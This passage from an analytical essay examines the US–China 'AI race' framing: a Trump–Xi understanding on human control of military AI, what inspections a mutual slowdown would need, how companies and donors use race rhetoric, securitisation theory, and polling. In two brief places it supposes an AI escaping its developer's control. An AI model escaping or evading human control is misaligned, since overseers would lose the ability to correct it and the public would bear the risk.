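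The most specific result came from Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement addresses the danger that a machine might start or escalate a war, but neither side put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement also leaves open what counts as a major action and how closely a person must review a machine's recommendation before approving it, and the Minab strike showed that a final human decision is not always much of a safeguard.

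Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi called on both countries to work together on the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. His call fits Bessent's statement but does not mention weapons. The article also criticizes the American rule on rented chips, issued three days before the presidents met.

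Neither country agreed to slow down. Nothing they announced limits the size of training runs, the use of AI in AI research or the release of new models, and the United States did not relax its chip controls. Trump told a reporter afterwards that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though at the summit he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the race, because keeping a human involved has "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, but that is also why the understanding was easy to agree on. A limit on development would require each side to give up something it believes it needs to win.

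The meetings are still useful. When enmity is moderate, each side's caution depends on what it expects of the other, and officials who talk regularly may be less likely to assume the worst. If an AI escaped its developer's control, a warning could stop the other government from mistaking the AI's actions for an attack. When enmity is high, talking will not be enough, and each side will want proof that the other is keeping its promises.

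### What a mutual slowdown would need

An agreement can work even at *e* = 0.8 if cheats are likely enough to be caught in time. Suppose both states promise to be careful, and each will go fast as soon as it catches the other cheating. A cheat who escapes detection gets 0.70, one who is caught in time gets 0.36, and a state that keeps its promise gets 0.57. Cheating is then the worse choice if the chance of being caught in time is above about 38%. Inspectors could miss some violations, but they would have to catch a cheat before it gained a decisive lead, which could mean within weeks if AI research speeds up.

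The countries would first have to choose a limit that someone can check. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also need to know how the chips were being used, since the same ones can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions. A limit on using AI to do AI research would be closer to what worries Amodei, but much harder to verify, because all the evidence would be inside the companies' own systems.

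Counting chips is difficult. The United States has not managed to stop smugglers from taking Nvidia's chips to China, even though an American company designs them. Chips that China makes for itself would be even harder to track, unless China let inspectors into its factories.

Outside evaluators are the most developed idea for checking what happens inside a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with some, but it invited them in, and they work under the same legal system as the company. A treaty between the United States and China would require each country's laboratories to accept evaluators whom the other government trusted, which neither government has offered.

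An inspector who sees how a laboratory trains its models could also pass the methods to a rival, and both countries already worry about spying. Armstrong and colleagues' result on information suggests that a country might take more risks if it learned from an inspection how close its rival was. Both problems would be smaller if inspectors reported only whether each side had kept to the limit, but each government would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement without seeing the evidence.

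Even good inspections might not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make counting chips in large data centres much less useful. An agreement based on compute could still delay superintelligence by some years, and its value would depend on what researchers learned about controlling AI in that time.

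The two countries could start by sharing AI safety methods, which requires no inspectors. Each has a reason to do so, because neither gains if the other loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues would share AI safety research in the same way, and think that doing so would also signal a wish to avoid a race.

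One possible drawback of sharing safer methods is that they can make speed more tempting. Suppose they cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 10% when one state is fast, and from 40% to 15% when both are. At *e* = 0.5, the two states would now race whatever they believed about each other. Sharing would therefore lower the risk from 40% to 15% if they had already been racing, but raise it from 5% to 15% if they had trusted each other enough to be careful. American and Chinese companies are already releasing new models every few weeks, so the situation at the end of 2026 looks closer to the case in which the states were already racing.

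## Who gains from the race framing and who pays

The two-state example gives each country a single payoff, as if all its people won or lost together. But a policy that a government adopts to stay ahead makes money for some people and leaves others worse off. There is strong evidence for the first premise of the power argument, that identifiable groups gain from the race framing. There is much less evidence that governments acted because of those groups' interests rather than a real danger from China.

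### How companies use the race story

In a 2026 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied how the technology industry has used the race framing. One of them summarised the paper in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The summary starts in 2017 and compares what companies said about China with what they wanted from the government at the time. It draws on congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, lobbying websites, official submissions and press reports.

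One finding is that the race framing persisted when US policy reversed, from President Biden's restrictions on chip sales to President Trump's push to export American technology. The summary links Biden's policy to Anthropic, Eric Schmidt and research groups such as RAND and CSET, and Trump's to advisers with ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the data company Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

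A history like this can establish who said what and when, but not what officials would have done if the companies had kept quiet. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) offers slightly better evidence of the companies' influence, from Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often brought up competition with other countries, and several senators then took up the idea that free development of AI protects American values. But senators also hear about China from intelligence agencies and voters, so the order in which people spoke at a hearing is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

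*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the sources cited in comments on proposed AI rules. Civil society groups cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This complicates the idea that industry as a whole captures regulators by knowing more than they do. According to the study, a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own research poses a greater risk.

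### From resisting rules to asking for support

The AI Now Institute divides the industry's use of the race framing into two phases. In the first, from the mid-2010s, companies used it mainly to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had visited Beijing to court the Chinese government.

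According to AI Now, the same argument was central to campaigns against a federal data protection law, an AI accountability bill and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The case against antitrust is that only very large companies can match China's, so limiting their size or conduct would weaken the country. This is open to doubt, because a dominant company can also slow innovation by buying its challengers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings* notes that the largest technology companies buy AI start-ups or, when they can't, hire away the founders and staff.

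In the second phase, which AI Now dates from about 2023 and calls the "AI arms race 2.0", companies also ask the state for investment, subsidies and, in some cases, export controls. Taxpayers lose out when a company gets a subsidy or a loan guarantee, whereas a company that escapes a privacy law hurts the people whose data the law would have protected.

The second phase has spread beyond the United States. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion initiative for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce its own AI. Because Nvidia sells chips to many countries, it gains when another government decides that it is falling behind.

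### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

The clearest example of both phases together is the 15-page submission that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House on 13 March 2025, when officials were preparing the Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China and writes that the document invokes China for every proposal. The document does so in each of its five policy areas, but not for every item within them. For example, its proposals to digitise government archives and to let families use education savings for technical training do not depend on a Chinese threat.

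| Request | Reason given | Who could bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models | State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones | People whom those laws would protect |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same work anyway | Writers, artists and publishers |
| Government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party shapes | Taxpayers |
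| Exemptions from federal environmental review, such as a national security waiver | Countries are competing for AI leadership | People who live near the sites |
| Faster approval of power lines | Delays put the American AI industry at a disadvantage | Electricity customers, depending on how regulators split the bill |
| Faster security approval of AI tools for federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for using AI in government | People whose data the agencies hold, if a quicker check misses a flaw |

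OpenAI's copyright request relies most heavily on the race argument. American courts allow some uses of protected work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, and OpenAI wanted the government to protect AI training under that doctrine. It wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

This argument is incomplete because the copyright section does not discuss whether a company that loses fair use could pay for a licence instead. Congress could also create a compulsory licence, which would let companies train on any published work for a fee set by law. American developers would then have the same data as under fair use, and the difference would be how much money went to writers and publishers. Fees could slow a small company down, and owners of old works can be hard to find, but these practical objections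 to a particular scheme do not establish that America would lose the race.

The same distinction applies to much of the table. The race may be a good reason to build a power line quickly, but the line carries the same electricity whoever pays for it. The race is therefore a reason to charge households instead of data centres only if the companies would otherwise build much less or much later, and OpenAI gives no estimate of that.

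Some requests would have burdened AI companies or benefited the public. OpenAI proposed requiring these companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". It also wanted federal agencies to test foreign models for back doors and develop standards for guarding against national security risks.

The Action Plan included several of the aims in OpenAI's response, such as faster approval of data centres, more government purchasing of AI and pressure on US states to avoid burdensome rules. This doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced the plan, because the archive at NITRD, a federal office for computing research, holds 10,068 responses to the government's request, and many of them probably overlap. OpenAI also wrote that it supported financing ideas the administration had "already proposed", so the government influenced the company too.

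### Contracts and appointments

Defence companies have used the race framing to argue for larger military budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country fastest to integrate new technology into its forces would win. Palantir also pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts that allow the government to spend up to $10 billion.

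The government gets software for this money, and in the Iran war it used Palantir's software to plan strikes much faster. A contract is therefore evidence that a company gained, but not that the public got a bad deal. Anyone claiming a bad deal would have to compare the price and performance with the alternatives.

Other companies have moved towards military work. AI Now records that OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses in early 2024, that Meta offered its Llama models for national security that November, and that Google ended its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

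Several officials who make AI policy came from the industry. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer lists David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Their $6 million was about 2.5% of the $239 million the fund raised, which might buy some goodwill but is unlikely to buy control.

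Officials also move from government to AI companies. Tarun Chhabra, who helped establish the Biden administration's chip controls, later defended such controls before the Senate as Anthropic's witness. Governments need people who understand AI, and most such people have worked for the companies or may want to. This makes conflicts of interest common, but it also makes a person's career poor evidence about any single decision.

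### Election money

The industry's largest political effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) launched in August 2025. It supports light federal regulation and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) lists OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as the network's main donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight and got half of its first $80 million from Anthropic.

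NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals from after the November 2026 election. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count, based on official filings, of money spent directly for or against candidates.

| | Light regulation | Stricter oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
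| Total spending (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Direct spending in filings to 20 October (UA.News) | About $34 million | About $39 million |
| Backed candidates who won (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The network spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary in June, and Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost 39% to 35%.

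Money did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Still, donors who want to block a law need less support than people who want to pass one, because a bill has to get through both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and past the president.

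Donors also pay to spread the race story itself. In May 2026 Wired reported that a non-profit linked to Leading the Future was offering influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video. One sample script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!" Some influencers did not say who was paying them. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, published in People's Daily, repeats these details with enthusiasm. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, so it has an obvious interest in discrediting American warnings about China, but that does not make Wired's report wrong.

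### Who carries the risk

Loan guarantees can expose taxpayers to a large risk without the government spending anything at first. Suppose the government guarantees $10 billion of loans for data centres, the borrowers have a 10% chance of defaulting, and lenders would recover 40% of the money if they did. The Treasury would pay $6 billion if the borrowers defaulted and nothing otherwise, so the guarantee has an expected cost of $600 million.

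Purchase guarantees carry a different risk, because a government that agrees to a fixed price for several years could pay far more than the market rate. OpenAI asked the government to commit to buying compute, partly to assure investors that there would be demand. In the same submission, it said the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Part of that fall comes from better software, so the price of compute itself falls more slowly.

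Without such guarantees, investors and lenders bear most of the losses if the boom ends badly. AI Now warns that the race framing makes AI companies look "too strategically important" to fail. If investors expect a rescue, they will lend at lower rates and take more risks, and the public will insure them without having agreed to. In October 2026 progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies. HR NEWS points out that nobody had formally proposed a bailout.

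Electricity customers may pay for new power lines. OpenAI acknowledged in its submission that the parties must agree "which customers pay higher electrical bills". If a line cost $1 billion and regulators charged half of it to two million households, each would pay $250 over the life of the line, plus interest. The actual amounts depend on local rules and on how much of the line the data centres use.

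The race framing's effect on workers is the hardest to trace. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* reports that Meta, Amazon and Salesforce have laid off thousands of people on the grounds that AI can do some of the work. But companies sometimes blame new technology for cuts they would have made anyway, and a business that can save money with AI has reason to do so with or without a race with China. Data centres also create jobs, at least during construction, and OpenAI promised "hundreds of thousands". The effect is clearer when officials cite the race as a reason to reject a specific protection for workers.

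Users can also gain from the AI boom. By March 2025 more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, many of them for free. Some of these users also help to pay for the boom through their taxes and electricity bills.

### When an interested speaker is right

A warning from someone who profits from it is weak evidence if they would probably give it even when the danger wasn't real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is close to a dangerous capability. A company that sells defences would give a warning 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 31%. A warning from an analyst with nothing to gain, who would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, should raise it to about 63%. The official should therefore largely ignore the company's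 warning and look for other evidence, but shouldn't lower the estimate because the company profits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on the race and then started an investment fund, which now manages over $1.5 billion and buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. He gains if governments follow his advice, but someone who sincerely expected an AI boom would make the same investments. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) expects profit to motivate companies that sell defence services and their investors, but she finds in the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. She adds that hostility to China is practically the only way to win support from both American parties for large public spending, so even a sincere speaker has reason to stress it.

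It is also hard to speak of a single industry interest, because companies draw opposite policy conclusions from the race framing, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over chip sales to China. AMD's chief executive Lisa Su took a middle position at a conference in September 2025. She accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology abroad, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). The Trump administration had by then planned to let AMD and Nvidia sell some chips to China and take 15% of the revenue, so the government had money at stake too. heise online's *OpenAI declares AI a "national security issue" and calls for US dominance* reports that Google asked for more open international markets than OpenAI did, and attributes the difference to their business models.

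Defenders of the race framing can cite these disagreements among companies as evidence that no single lobby invented it. Critics can reply that each company's version suits its own business. Both are right, and the critics' point is a reason to give less weight to what any one company recommends.

Many advocates of the race framing have no evident financial stake in it. He and Heeks conclude that state actors and policy commentators largely shape talk of an AI cold war, although critics in the literature they review say it serves technology firms and defence contractors. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that if America falls behind on AI it "will fall behind everywhere". Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, bases his case for tight chip controls partly on Chinese companies' own statements that they lack compute. Readers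 can check those statements without trusting Feith or the institute.

Critics of the race also have funders, so if funding discredited an argument, it would discredit both sides. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That foundation also funded RAND and CSET, which helped shape the Biden administration's race policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic pays for much of the campaign for stricter AI laws.

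### How to tell interest from danger

A critic who says that interest drove a decision needs evidence that would look different if officials had acted out of honest concern. Five kinds would help:

- The company wanted the same policy before it ever mentioned China.
- Its warnings change when its business does, while the evidence about China stays the same.
- It opposes another policy that would protect the country just as well but earn the company less.
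- Private messages or records contradict what it says in public.
- Officials overrule advisers who have nothing to gain, soon after lobbying by people who do.

Private statements give mixed evidence on whether people who use the race framing believe it. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". But Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials said in every private conversation that their aim was to beat China in AI. They probably believed in the race, since they kept bringing it up when they had no audience to persuade.

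The strongest evidence that danger, or at least a belief in it, drove a decision is that the government acted against companies with access to officials. The chip controls of October 2022 cost Nvidia sales in one of its largest markets. The November 2026 rule on rented chips did so again, although Nvidia had given money to Trump's inauguration and, two months before the rule, its chief executive had backed Trump in opposing a slowdown.

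The decision to sell China better chips is harder to explain. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology executives had made as much profit as they could under the controls and so looked abroad, which helped to shift policy from containing China to exporting American technology. Officials may also have doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and an official who believes that has less reason to fear China's access to chips. Both explanations predict more sales. But if the government came to take superintelligence seriously, officials who acted on their beliefs would tighten the controls, while officials who acted for the companies would not. By December 2026 Trump was regularly speaking of superintelligence, and his administration had restricted rented chips but left the licences for Nvidia's H200 in place.

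## What the race framing leaves out of political debate

The Commerce Department already had the power to decide on the H200 licences and the rule about rented chips, so Congress did not have to vote on either. Critics say the race framing similarly leaves much of AI policy to a few officials and companies, and keeps some questions from being raised at all. Depoliticisation and securitisation are theories of how this happens, and both are older than the current debate about AI.

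### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

In 2001, the British political scientist Peter Burnham described depoliticisation as a way of governing in which ministers distance themselves from a decision so that voters stop blaming them for it. One of his cases was British economic policy under Tony Blair, whose government let the Bank of England set interest rates. A rate rise still hurt borrowers and helped savers, but a minister could now say it was the Bank's decision.

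In *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), the political scientist Colin Hay described three ways to depoliticise an issue. A government can hand it to an independent body, or people can come to see it as a private matter or as fate. If AI threatens jobs, for example, a government might leave the problem to an industry panel, tell workers that retraining is up to them, or say that nobody can slow AI down because China won't. Race arguments mostly work in the third way.

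The theory of securitisation comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. As *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) explains, it treats security as a status that people give to an issue, which they do in three steps:

1. A speaker with some authority declares that the issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life.
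2. The audience whose consent the speaker needs accepts this. Until then, the speaker has only made an attempt.
3. The government sets aside rules it would normally follow, for example by keeping decisions secret or restricting rights.

The theory is vague about who the audience is, which could be voters, legislators or a handful of officials. It also can't be used to judge whether a threat is real. A government that suspends normal rules during an invasion has securitised the invasion, and it may be right to do so.

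Depoliticisation usually makes an issue less visible, but a securitised issue may be in the news every day while fewer people have a say in it.

### Where race talk has worked

Plenty of people use the language of war. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". Sankar's audience could buy Palantir's shares, but it had no power to suspend a law.

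Race arguments seem to work better when the executive can act alone than when legislators have to answer for a vote. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected the proposal to shield AI companies from state laws, although Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, had argued that America should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chip controls needed only the agreement of officials. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as another success for securitisation, and these too are mainly up to officials.

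New America's *The Rise of Techno Nationalism* (2023) warns of a school of thought in which national security should outweigh domestic demands for civil rights and transparency. Under this approach, the report adds, intelligence and security agencies lead technology policy, while trade officials and the public have less influence.

### Questions that a national total cannot answer

When people say that the United States has 16 times as much AI compute as China, they count every American chip equally, whether a public laboratory or a private company owns it. Someone who looks only at that total has no reason to ask about ownership. National income also leaves out how the gains from AI are divided. It can rise while the share that goes to workers falls, as it did in 2026.

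The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not yet strongly polarised politics in advanced democracies. Race talk is unlikely to fully explain this weak polarisation, because Germany and Italy are not contenders for first place in AI. Parties may also be waiting to see how many jobs AI replaces.

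Surveillance comes up in race arguments, but mostly as something China does, which can make American practices look acceptable by comparison. Supporters of the race say that people in a democracy can at least go to court if a company or an agency misuses AI. Povolny answers that Trump had threatened to ignore court rulings.

People still debate all of these questions publicly, as the rival to the Action Plan and the 2026 election campaigns showed. The more defensible criticism of the race framing is that officials who judge a policy by its effect on their country's lead in AI will treat the answers as secondary.

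### Countries outside the two powers

People in most countries outside the United States and China have little say over how developers build and test frontier models. Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) argues that they deserve a say. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports that the essay cites Epoch AI figures for new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026. The United States received about 72% of it, China 10% and everyone else 18%. A United Nations scientific panel counted only the 500 largest AI supercomputers and put the share outside the two countries at 10%, according to *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, an opinion article in India's Hindustan Times.

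Talk of a "values war" between America and China also treats other countries as though they had no values of their own, as the AI Now Institute points out. In a series of essays from Cambridge's AI and Geopolitics Project, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues that the arms race metaphor makes a middle power's interest in having its own AI look like choosing a side. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes the essays.

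Rivalry can also give smaller countries something to bargain with. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and China's president offered AI training to developing countries. India stayed out and had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Without a competitor, neither power would have to court other governments. But the Hindustan Times article warns that a seat in an organisation does not guarantee influence, and it is still unclear how the Shanghai body will work.

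The rest of the world also doesn't necessarily want stricter rules than the two powers do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

An argument about power that considers only the United States also leaves out countries such as Kenya. If regulators broke up an American AI company, its data centres would still be in the United States, and people in Kenya would have no more say over them than before.

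### Suspicion of Chinese and Asian American researchers

The race framing also harms people whom others associate with the rival. McInerney connects the AI race to a colonial habit of using machines to rank peoples as civilised or barbarian. In a later article, *Yellow Techno-Peril*, she argues that American coverage makes cooperation seem impossible by presenting the race as a clash between civilisations, and that it treats Chinese people in the United States as an extension of the Chinese state. She recalls the murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom two men beat to death near Detroit in 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs.

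Her main recent example is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to catch people passing American technology to China. Prosecutors brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to the magazine Physics World. The department closed the programme in 2022, citing perceptions that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

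SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises a 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues on scientists leaving the United States. After the programme began, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75%, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. In a survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 61% had thought about leaving and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. The programme cannot explain all the departures, because China was also spending more on research and the pandemic disrupted many careers. It also covered technology in general, so the figures show how suspicion of China can affect scientists but are only indirect evidence of the AI race's effects.

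Policies that drive researchers to Chinese universities are awkward for people who want America to win, because they help China regardless of their effect on secrecy. Kai Li, a computer scientist quoted by Physics World, says that losing talent to other countries is itself "causing national security issues".

Some lawyers think the China Initiative has resumed without the name. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports claims by immigration lawyers and activists that the Trump administration is increasingly targeting Chinese scientists. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said most of the investigations had not led to formal charges, according to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. Another lawyer said the authorities now prefer civil penalties, which attract less attention. These lawyers deal with the people under investigation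 but do not see the intelligence behind the cases.

Some of the suspicion has a basis. In April 2026 a Chinese researcher at Indiana University pleaded guilty in a case involving smuggled bacteria samples, and a former California mayor has admitted acting as an illegal agent of China. These cases concern individuals, yet NextShark reports that one in five American adults told pollsters that Chinese Americans are a threat to society. Advocates for Asian Americans ask that investigations start from evidence about a person's conduct rather than from ethnicity. This would also waste less of investigators' time.

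The suspicion can extend to anyone who talks to Chinese experts. Allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*. If the two countries are ever to agree on limits, their researchers will need such conversations.

### Criticism that helps the industry

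In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that critics of the industry can also distract people from questions of power. They describe five "decoys", debates that seem to challenge AI companies but draw attention away from the investors, suppliers and officials who are building the industry. These debates are about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, which jobs it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it.

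The race framing is part of the debate about whether AGI is inevitable. If someone will build AGI regardless, risky investments start to look necessary and local objections look like delays. Vertesi and colleagues note that industry figures invoke the Manhattan Project and the space race but leave out the nuclear scientists' guilt and their later work against the spread of the bomb. Even a company that consults the public can reinforce the idea that AGI is inevitable, if it asks people how to improve a product but not whether to build it.

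Vertesi and colleagues use Sam Altman's 2023 Senate appearance, where he asked for a new agency to license AI developers, as their example for regulation. A licence can protect the companies that already have one, and railway owners once shaped laws in the same way. Vertesi and colleagues prefer rules aimed at a company's position in the market, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on "gatekeeper" companies. They are less impressed by the EU's AI Act, which often leaves companies to assess the risks of their own systems.

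This warning is useful but hard to test. Critics can say that a company opposes regulation to protect its profits or asks for it to protect its position, so whatever the company does seems to confirm the theory. To show that a particular rule is a decoy, a critic would need evidence that it left the largest companies stronger than they would have been without it. And if developers could lose control of an advanced system, better safety research would matter even if it made them richer.

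### Does race talk change people's minds?

If the race framing closes down debate, people who hear it might become more willing to accept fast development. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an early test. All respondents, who were American adults, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

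- One said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements: that more should be spent on military AI, even if this made the arms race worse, and that America should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

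On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so many of them did not see arming and cooperating as alternatives. The article about staying ahead made little difference. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military spending by 27%.

That result suggests a warning about racing can be more persuasive than a call to race, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The Hawking article gave the same warning about war without the same effect. The experiment also could not show how people respond to hearing about a race for the first time, because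 all the participants had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment also predates ChatGPT.

Newer experiments test related questions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's environmental effects. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, so a short message can change people's views on AI policy. Zhang and Zu's pilot study, *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology. Advanced technology scored an average of 3.5 if an American company owned it and 2.6 if the owner came from a competing country. That fits the idea that rivalry makes people wary of foreign products, but the sample is small and the study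 did not test whether rivalry makes people oppose rules for American companies.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A year earlier, 62% of voters wanted strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", and 20% wanted fewer rules, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The wording probably increased support for strict rules, since few people would object to making AI safe and fair.

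Other polls seem to contradict this. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's framing, and that people who know more about AI care more about U.S. leadership. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought American leadership was extremely or very important, and another 34% thought it was somewhat important. But *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which people cared more about guardrails than about beating China, though artists who want stronger copyright protection paid for the poll.

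The polls are easier to reconcile if most people want both safety and the lead in AI, but put safety first when they have to choose. Swartz finds this pattern, since a majority of voters also supported keeping the lead and slowing China's AI. A hypothetical question cannot show how voters would choose in a crisis, when losing the lead might seem much worse.

Most Americans do not share Trump's view that their country is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was. In an earlier survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 52% rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of American research. Many people may therefore want stricter rules even though they think their country is behind.

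Race talk has therefore not persuaded most Americans to give up on regulation, but it might still affect policy, because officials decide chip controls and visa rules. No one has run a comparable experiment on officials. Averages can also hide differences between the parties. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important to lead. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) argues that people may accept limits on their freedoms during a foreign threat if leaders of their own party ask for them.

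### What the power framing can miss

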